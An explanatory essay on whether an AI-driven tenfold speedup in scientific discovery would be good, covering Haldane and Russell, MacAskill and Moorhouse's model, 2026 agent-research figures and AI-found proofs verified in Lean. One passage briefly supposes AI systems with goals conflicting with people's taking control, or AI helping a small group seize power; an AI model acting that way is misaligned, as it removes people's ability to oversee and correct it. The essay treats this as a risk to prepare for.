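# Would a tenfold AI-driven speedup in scientific discovery be good or bad?

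## What a speedup in discovery means and why its value is disputed

Scientific discovery means producing new, correct results, such as proofs, drug candidates or measured effects. For most of history, its pace depended on how many people did research and what tools they had. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the work, and some forecasters expect it to compress a century of discovery into a decade. At that tenfold speedup, each calendar year would produce as much discovery as ten years at the recent pace. A student who took a four-year degree would graduate into a field with forty years of new results, and lecturers, regulators and armies would have had only those four years to absorb them.

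Whether a tenfold speedup would be good depends on two questions, which can have different answers: would it advance intellectual progress, and would people live better and more safely? Intellectual progress here means growth in both discovery and people's understanding, in philosophy, ethics and the social sciences as well as the natural sciences. Research on how a virus spreads may teach virologists a great deal but still leave everyone worse off if someone uses it to make a weapon. A drug that works for reasons nobody can explain helps patients but adds little to understanding.

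### Three meanings of faster progress

"Faster progress" can mean more results per year. In this sense, a laboratory that used to measure the melting points of a hundred new compounds a year and now measures a thousand has sped up, whether or not anyone uses the measurements.

A speedup in discovery can also mean more understanding per year. People understand a result when they grasp why it holds, which lets them explain, teach and extend it. For example, chemists gain understanding when they work out why one family of compounds melts at low temperatures and can predict how a new member will behave before they make it.

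A speedup can also mean earlier practical benefits. Suppose one of the compounds stores heat well, and a firm sells a heating system based on it in 2030 rather than 2045. Households gain fifteen years of cheaper heating, even if the chemists never learn why the compound stores heat well.

In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer distinguish the useful results of science from understanding. They imagine an alien species that lands on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to find out. Scientists would still have plenty to do, because learning what the aliens know might take generations. They also use the example of chess, in which the computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 the program AlphaZero had taught itself to play at a level no human will match. Yet more people play chess now than ever before,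 and grandmasters use the programs as coaches.

The chess example supports less than it seems to. People play chess for its own sake, so a stronger machine does not make the game less worthwhile, whereas a patient wants a treatment that works and may not care who understands it. The example does show that people can learn from a machine that outclasses them. But a grandmaster can study one game for a week, and the example does not show that human learning would keep up if the machine's results arrived ten times faster.

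### The case for speed and the case against it

The case for speed starts with past progress. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey cites an estimate that yearly income per person in Western countries rose from $426 in the year 1000 to $25,399 in 2006, and people also came to live much longer. Many of the problems that research could solve are urgent, especially disease, because more people die of an illness the longer it takes to find a cure.

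The case against speed is that dangerous powers would arrive sooner along with the useful ones. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear this, and Bailey sets out to rebut them. Legislatures, courts and treaty bodies would also have less time to adjust to each new power before the next one came. And discoveries might come faster than people could understand them, leaving people dependent on things that nobody could explain or repair.

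The points on both sides are compatible, and people disagree mostly about whether protective work would speed up too. If vaccines, safety inspections and laws all came ten times faster, the worry about dangerous powers would be much weaker, but if only laboratory work sped up, the gap between a new danger and the response to it would grow.

The disagreement can exist within a single company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 6 September, that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and help build defences against dangerous systems. It added that it did not yet know how to fully automate AI research safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate essay at the same time. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki described growing dangers and called on AI companies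 to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory.

### Haldane and Russell

The argument is at least a century old. J. B. S. Haldane, a Cambridge biochemist, made the hopeful case to a university society called the Heretics in February 1923 and published it as *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924). He began with the case against science, recalling a 1915 battle in which the shell smoke looked more important than the few men in view, and a new star over India that he suggested might have been a world whose inhabitants had blown it up in an experiment. He doubted that anyone would stop research, since capitalists profited from it and rival nations would not give up the advantage. He credited medicine with raising the average lifespan to forty-five, when four hundred years earlier most people had died in childhood. He answered the objection that man armed with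 science is like "a baby with a box of matches" by arguing that new power forces moral change. Idealists had urged nations to unite for centuries, but governments formed the League of Nations only after chemists and engineers had made war so destructive. He thought applied science tends to "magnify injustices until they become too intolerable to be borne", and ordinary people then end them. He granted that the lesson might take another world war or two, and that such a war might delay world government by a couple of thousand years. He concluded that the outlook was hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers.

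The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that long experience of statesmen had made him sceptical. He feared that "dominant groups" would use science to increase their own power. He argued that science helps those in power carry out their purposes, so whether it does good or harm depends on what those purposes are, and he thought those of his own time were mainly evil. People had used the extra output of industry first to raise more children, then to live more comfortably, and finally to put more labour into war. Railways and the telegraph had let central governments give orders at a distance and send troops if anyone disobeyed. Russell also argued that instincts suited to old conditions can do harm when conditions change suddenly. Wolves need a fierce hunger because food is scarce, but dogs inherit that hunger and overeat when they can. Humans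 have likewise inherited instincts of power and rivalry, and industry has given them the means to fight too much. He did not expect science to cure this fault. If physiologists discovered an injection that made rulers kind, they would want to use it only if they were already kind themselves. Otherwise they would earn titles and fortunes by injecting recruits to make them ferocious.

Haldane and Russell both thought that scientific war made some form of world government necessary and that morals lagged behind power. They disagreed about whether power itself corrects the lag. Haldane thought disaster would teach people. Russell thought nothing in science supplies better aims, and that a world government would probably come by force and be cruel at first. Events since have not settled the matter. The second world war that Haldane half expected came, and governments founded the United Nations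 after it, but no world government followed. Russell's fear that science would destroy civilisation has not come true, and people's lives have kept getting longer.

The pace of discovery matters to both arguments. Haldane's mechanism works only if people have time to suffer from an evil, recognise it and organise against it, and if enough of them survive the disaster to learn from it. He could be calm about a delay of two thousand years because he looked at history as a geologist might. Russell thought the sudden arrival of new powers was itself part of the problem. Both thought people and institutions were short of wisdom, the ability to judge which aims are worth pursuing and to use new powers well. A tenfold speedup in discovery would not by itself give them more of it.

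### How much AI speeds up research now

Some of the most detailed measurements come from companies that build AI and use it in their own research. They mostly concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

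A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, updated the figures to October. Agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the top researchers' agent bills at $23,000 a day and reported OpenAI's remark that humans are still central to AI development.

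Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work and that humans remained involved. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, partly qualified this in a *Financial Times* interview of 29 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their successors, a major factor in the quality of the laboratory's recent models and in their faster release. He did not claim that the process runs on its own.

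These statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because OpenAI's percentages describe tasks and Google's October finding describes the overall pace of progress. The percentages can rise quickly while the overall pace barely changes. Kavukcuoglu's faster schedule is weak evidence that the overall pace has changed, since the four models Google released between 13 October and 18 November were variants of one generation. His remark about quality is stronger evidence, but a major factor in recent gains could just be keeping progress at its previous pace as other sources of improvement diminish.

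### Why faster tasks need not make a faster field

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warns that the 3.1 figure does not mean research is moving three times as fast. The figure counts the hours agents run, and an agent can run all day without discovering anything.

Speeding up one step of a project may do little to speed up the whole project. Take a project that lasts ten months, with nine spent on coding and analysis and one spent waiting for access to an instrument. If AI makes the nine months of work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 months and is about 5.3 times faster overall. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, the month of waiting would remain, so the project could be at most ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: when a share *p* of the time goes to steps that become *s* times faster, the whole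 becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. In medicine, the slow step, or bottleneck, is often the trial on patients, which takes years however quickly someone designs the drug. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own work. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and it says that computing power may limit them more and that a failure at any one step can hold back the entire loop.

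Checking also takes time. Suppose a researcher gives an AI tasks that would each take three hours by hand, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures. At October's success rate of 46%, the researcher still spends an average of about 2.1 hours per task, which makes the work about 1.4 times faster. If checking a result takes as long as producing it, there is no gain. More finished tasks also do not bring proportionally more discoveries, because in many fields new ideas have been getting harder to find.

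Amdahl's law may understate the speedup because it assumes that people go on doing the same steps in the same proportions. Researchers can rearrange their work, for instance by running a hundred experiments where they would once have thought hard about which one to run. They can also work around obstacles. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power devoted to them fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. That figure measures computing use, though, and the replacement experiments may have been worth less. AI research is also a favourable case, since most of its experiments run on computers. A field that has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover will probably gain less from the same agents.

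### Four questions

How much good or harm a speedup does in a particular field depends largely on four things.

People may not be able to check results as fast as they arrive. A computer can check a formal proof line by line if it is written in a language made for the purpose, but most results have no such test. Even the success rates in OpenAI's September report exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

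The value of faster discovery depends partly on whether people come to understand the results. A run of successes can also pull a whole field towards the problems that the new method solves. Haldane thought that Pasteur's discovery of the cause of infectious disease saved many lives but drew medicine away from physiology, and that without it doctors would have been better able to cope with kidney disease and cancer.

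Even discoveries that are not weapons can cause trouble if society does not respond in time. Haldane's example was the English landed estate, which worked as long as the owner died at about forty and left it to a son of twenty who had grown up there. Once medicine kept the father alive until eighty, the son inherited at fifty, by which time he was a colonel or a stockbroker and could not run it.

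The value of faster discovery depends partly on whether mistakes can be undone. A mathematician can withdraw a false theorem, but some mistakes in other fields can't be reversed. In the imaginary history of the twentieth century in Haldane's *Daedalus*, a scientist invents an alga that fertilises soil. In 1942 a strain escapes into the sea and turns the surface of the tropical Atlantic to jelly for two months. The story ends fairly well, with plenty of fish and a sea that stays purple, but nobody can recall the alga.

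## A century of discovery in ten years: MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment

People are more likely to make an irreversible mistake when they have little time to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a decade in which people face a century's worth of decisions that carry this risk. Will MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a researcher at Forethought, which published the paper in March 2025.

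MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine everything people discovered, invented and argued for between 1925 and 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. An aeroplane flies nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, in early 1927. The real gap, from December 1938 to July 1945, would shrink to about 240 days, so the paper's figure is a little low. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As Europe's colonial empires dissolve, thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year.

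In the thought experiment, the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine whose captain wrongly believes that war has started, has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that if they had had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's guess about a single crisis, though few people were better placed to make it.

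### Why the danger comes from unequal speedup

Taken literally, the replay should not worry anyone. If every process ran ten times as fast, including the president's thoughts, his 20 minutes would feel to him like more than three hours, and he would make the same decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that an equal speedup would only make the same history happen sooner.

A real speedup would be uneven, because AI can make research faster but it is much harder to speed up how people think, learn and talk to each other, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because of this rule. If discovery ran ten times faster, 15 days would bring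 as much new science as five months do now.

Speeding up technology is therefore like slowing down everything else. In the paper's other version of the thought experiment, events happen on their real dates from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. Each of the president's advisers would have been awake for less than 22 hours during the thirteen days of the missile crisis, which is close to the single day that Robert Kennedy feared.

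A speedup in discovery would differ somewhat even from this version. The pace of the missile crisis depended on ships, letters and the people on both sides, and faster laboratories would not have changed that, so the crisis might still have lasted thirteen days. But in the seventeen years between Hiroshima and the crisis, governments got used to nuclear weapons and worked out how to threaten each other without using them. If technology alone had moved ten times faster, the arsenals of 1962 would have arrived about 21 months after the first bomb, and leaders would have had much less experience to draw on.

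MacAskill also expects AI to produce new ideas faster than they spread. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that many of the ideas that have upended societies, such as atheism, communism and feminism, came from people sitting and constructing arguments, which he expects AI to do quickly. But arguments did not produce all the moral and political changes of the last century. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 had just lived through a world war. Haldane thought people learned morality from that sort of experience, and a faster supply of arguments would not replace it.

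### Decisions that are hard to reverse

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a development a grand challenge if how it is handled would greatly affect the value of present and future life. Several of these challenges concern who holds power. AI systems whose goals conflict with people's might take control, or a small group of people might do so with AI's help. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. A regime could also build its values into the AI systems that enforce them and copy those systems exactly, so that its enforcers' values never changed.

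Other challenges come from weapons, such as engineered viruses and swarms of drones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Countries might also race to claim resources in space. Russia multiplied its territory about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and that land still adds to its power. A country or company that reached the asteroids first might gain a larger and longer-lasting advantage.

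Some decisions would be hard even with plenty of time. If AI systems might be conscious, legislators would have to decide what protection they deserve without knowing whether they feel anything. Giving each copy a vote would let whichever system copied itself fastest win elections. AI could also make propaganda more persuasive, or check facts and arguments more patiently than any human does. The list also includes opportunities. A century of technological progress might more than double average incomes, and governments could share the gains widely or let a few people keep them.

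Most of these problems would arise even if discovery were slower. An army of obedient machines, for example, would threaten democracy whether it arrived in 2035 or in 2125. A faster pace shortens the time to prepare and makes the decisions overlap, so the same parliament might have to settle drone warfare, the rights of digital minds and mining claims on the moon within one term. The faster pace matters most for decisions that nobody can reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people cannot leave all of these decisions to later, wiser AI systems.

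### The estimate of AI research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow AI down. Forethought's short newsletter summary, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the stronger claim that people should expect this, and adds that the acceleration may well begin before 2030.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year. AI effort starts small, so at first its growth makes little difference to the total. It eventually reaches what they call parity, when it matches the work of all the world's human researchers, roughly ten million people, and after that it makes up most of the total. They think parity is likely within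 two decades and could come much sooner. Their decade of accelerated progress begins at parity, so they are not predicting a century of progress between 2025 and 2035.

The 25-fold figure comes from multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running finished AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the same chips can run ten times as many copies. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its GPT-3.5 model. By early 2025, a model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, cost about $0.04 per million.

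MacAskill and Moorhouse base the tenfold figure on trends in AI training. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase effective training power more than tenfold a year. The estimate assumes that developers use the whole gain to make models cheaper to run, although they could also use it to make models more capable, which might be worth more. It also leaves out a further threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training run, which would raise the 25-fold figure to 75-fold.

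Other parts of the estimate are generous. According to one of the paper's footnotes, making a model twice as cheap to run takes about four times the effective training power. At that rate, a tenfold gain in effective training power makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI research effort grows about eightfold a year. The price of passing a multiple-choice test may also fall faster than the price of doing research. And the trends depend on each other, because investors would have less reason to pay for chips if the algorithms stopped improving.

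The paper's claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort is also misleading. It compares yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%, but both quantities compound. At these rates, AI effort doubles about 80 times as often as human effort, about every eleven weeks compared with about every eighteen years.

The argument still holds after these corrections because it does not depend on 25-fold growth. In the paper's conservative case, training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity, AI does not accelerate its own improvement, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year.

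### From research effort to technology

Ten times as many researchers make less than ten times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work and because people tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

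The paper represents both effects with a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the exponent λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work, and the exponent β at 2.4 to allow for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

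For technology to grow ten times faster than this for ten years, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because of duplication. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain the new pace as ideas get harder to find, which multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29, over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. If effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year.

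In the conservative case, AI research effort rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity. Diminishing returns offset most of this increase, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still calculate more than 300 years of technological progress. That leaves a wide margin for error, since doubling the effort each year would be enough for a century of progress.

The margin is less reassuring than it looks because nobody has tested the formula under such conditions. Bloom and colleagues fitted it to decades in which research effort grew by about 4% a year. The formula also measures technology by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra labour and capital do not explain. This measure rises when firms adopt an old invention, but not when someone produces a proof that nobody uses. So the calculation concerns useful technology more than discovery, and it does not measure understanding.

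### Inputs that have changed since 2025

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect more recent evidence. Their co-authors include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Two of MacAskill and Moorhouse's three inputs now look too low, and the third looks like the bottom of a very wide range.

| Input | March 2025 paper | Figure in Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper |
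|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI can complete | doubles about every 7 months | has doubled about every 3 months since 2024 |
| Training computation needed for a given ability | falls about 3-fold a year | halves every 4.5 months, or falls about 6-fold a year |
| Price of running a model of a given ability | falls about 10-fold a year | falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability |

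The evidence that AI can do research has also improved. In early 2025 it was mostly scores on science questions and on programming tasks of a few hours. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI completed 26% of research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

They also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is enough for the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the ten million human researchers in the world. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about ten, and it assumes that OpenAI serves no customers and that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's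 models. Still, it suggests that parity is delayed less by a shortage of chips than by AI systems' inability to do the whole job.

The conservative case leaves out recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that this loop would accelerate once AI did the research. It would accelerate only if doubling the research effort more than doubled the quality of the software. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of quality for each doubling of effort in three areas of AI research. If those figures held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after full automation. But two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below one, where progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years of rapid growth in computing power, so they may include gains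 that came from chips rather than software.

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), efficiency gains make AI researchers cheaper to run and so increase the number at work, much as population growth does. Capability gains raise the limit on what research can achieve but add no labour. Lasting acceleration therefore needs efficiency gains, which the 25-fold estimate counts. In the model, tasks that lag behind also become bottlenecks and eventually determine the pace of research.

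### Thinking is only one input

All of this concerns AI's ability to think, but research also needs laboratories, instruments, technicians and experiments that take a fixed time. Even Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently, accept that AI systems far better than humans might not speed up technological progress much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance very quickly while particle physics barely progressed. They also expect AI to learn far more from each experiment, since it could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing them. AI systems doing research would also have abilities that no person has, such as expertise in many fields at once.

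The point about averages is correct, but it changes the implications of the thought experiment. The century from 1925 to 2025 included antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons. Governments could handle a decade of major advances in mathematics, with few new medicines or machines, much more easily than a decade of inventions like these. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he did not know how much knowing all of mathematics would change the world, and that it might matter less than the invention of the atomic bomb.

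The paper also includes physical inputs in its formula, weighting thinking at 70% and physical work and equipment at 30%. If physical inputs did not grow at all, AI effort would have to jump about 80-fold at the start, instead of 21.5-fold, and then grow by 57% a year. The total increase over the decade would be roughly 7,400-fold, still far below ten-million-fold.

This version of the formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, which many economists doubt. However well a thousand chemists plan their use of a shared instrument, it still takes one reading at a time. Suppose the weights stay at 70 and 30 but thinking substitutes for physical work only half as easily (an elasticity of substitution of one half, where the paper assumes one). Then unlimited thinking, with the same laboratories as before, would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold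 and make progress at most about 2.5 times faster. Even then, a tenfold speedup would need more than six times as many laboratories immediately, and still more each year after that.

According to the literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects hard-to-improve steps to limit how much AI can help produce ideas. In a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, AI can automate both research and production, yet the tasks that improve slowly still hold growth back. In a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026), however, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads from task to task fast enough. The models' results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how easily one input can replace another and how fast automation spreads. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay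 hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report a related doubt in a footnote, raised by the economist Philip Trammell. As the number of researchers grows, they may run out of work that can be done in parallel, leaving only experiments that must be done one after another. Under a simple formula for this, multiplying research effort by ten million makes progress only about 13 times faster, even if ideas do not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold speedup is then no longer clear, especially once ideas do get harder to find.

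*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu to make a broader sceptical case: slow innovation in one industry can hold back every industry that depends on it, and falling research productivity makes the missing innovation more expensive to find. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research gets harder but calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. Both could be right, since AI could speed up discovery threefold, for example, which would be a significant gain but well short of tenfold.

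MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, do not share many of his views either. They tend to expect the steady progress of the last hundred years to continue. He used to reason similarly but now trusts detailed accounts of how a change would happen, which he thinks gave better predictions about covid, solar power and AI. He admitted he had compared the two approaches only informally.

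### Faster decisions and slower adoption

AI could speed up decisions as well as discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help a great deal, but a minister would still have to read the advice, trust it and win a vote. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to hand work over to AI quickly, but governments to do so slowly because of rules on purchasing and data privacy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether Congress could sit 24 hours a day, with members in shifts. MacAskill doubted this would be nearly enough, and both thought Congress would probably be too slow to agree to it.

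Slow institutions might also protect people from the speedup by delaying the use of new inventions. If a country takes ten years to license a machine, its citizens have ten years to get used to it, even if an AI designed it in a week. MacAskill considers deliberate resistance of this kind one of the strongest reasons to expect slower change. He observes that governments often restrain a technology without any formal agreement. Scientists have not cloned humans, although he thinks they could have long ago. After an international outcry, China imprisoned He Jiankui, a scientist who had edited the genes of twin girls. Thousands of small restrictions could slow AI in the same way. But he expects growing pressure to lift such restrictions as the technology improves, because any country that did so could grow much faster than the others.

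The need for approval also slows some technologies more than others. New drugs and power stations need licences, but a military laboratory can work in secret and a programmer can release software overnight. Slow approval could therefore delay many of a speedup's benefits while doing little about some of its dangers.

### What the argument does and does not claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a tenfold speedup would bring distinctive challenges, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, and that people should start preparing now. They do not argue that it would be worse than the usual pace, and they acknowledge that the last century brought chaos and tragedy but left the world richer, freer and more knowledgeable.

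MacAskill is less neutral when he speaks for himself. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects the pace to be too fast and recommends slowing it. He thought economic growth of about 10% a year, rather than 50% or 100%, would be good because living standards would rise very quickly.

That preference is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, in which a tenfold speedup means productivity growth of 12.5% a year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since an economy also grows when it adds workers and machines, but they are close enough that he seems mostly worried about something faster than a century of discovery in a decade. He thinks several centuries in a decade, or even a thousand years, are possible. Wiblin compared 10% growth to China's at its fastest. But China grew that fast partly by adopting technologies that other countries had already tried, and it could learn from their mistakes.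 If the whole world grew at that rate on new discoveries, there would be no earlier users to learn from.

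## Mathematics in 2026: proofs that arrive faster than people can understand them

Mathematics is the clearest case so far of a whole field speeding up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it might be. Most mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and computers can check formal proofs line by line, so the most likely bottleneck is human understanding.

### Two Millennium problems in eleven weeks

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Over the next 25 years mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November 2026, AI helped solve two more.

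One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that mathematicians at OpenAI showed on 8 September that it sometimes can. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof, which applies to a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

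On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, put the number of papers at 722 in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Three of the papers contained a sign error. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

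On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the actual number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which similarly limits the error when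 counting primes in a sequence such as 3, 13, 23, 33.

We can't infer a growth rate from these dates, because the companies chose famous problems, and a problem's fame is a poor measure of how much its solution adds to mathematics. But the change extends well beyond famous problems. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

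### What a computer check establishes

Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, without a readable paper. He first said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, but the following Monday he called that figure a joke and said he had been trying to make the text as long as possible (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Reading that at twenty pages a day would take more than eight years.

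Nobody had to read the proof to find out whether it was correct. One day after the release, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof. They had run four checks, which Buzzard had described on his blog eight days earlier.

They made sure the statement was right. Lean checks a proof against the statement someone typed in, and a small slip there can change the meaning. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Writing this in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, since Lean's library, Mathlib, already contained an expert-vetted statement of it. Others are much harder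 to state. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, and a mistake in any of the definitions could change its meaning.

They also compiled the code, which means Lean processed all of it without finding an error. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, this took 21 hours on a powerful rented computer. Dozens of people did it anyway, and all obtained the same exported file of raw proof steps.

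Code that compiles might still prove the wrong theorem. For example, the author might have redefined the zeta function as something simpler somewhere in the 17 million lines. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contained only the theorem's statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the one in Alpöge's code, and the two matched exactly.

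The remaining worry was a bug in Lean itself. Its kernel, the small program that does the final checking, has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. The communities ran the exported proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved to reject every false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The export contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checkers.

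Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and posted them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not added an extra assumption. After these checks, the truth of the Riemann hypothesis is more certain than that of most published theorems.

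A readable proof might have taken longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres's digest, another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. People using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

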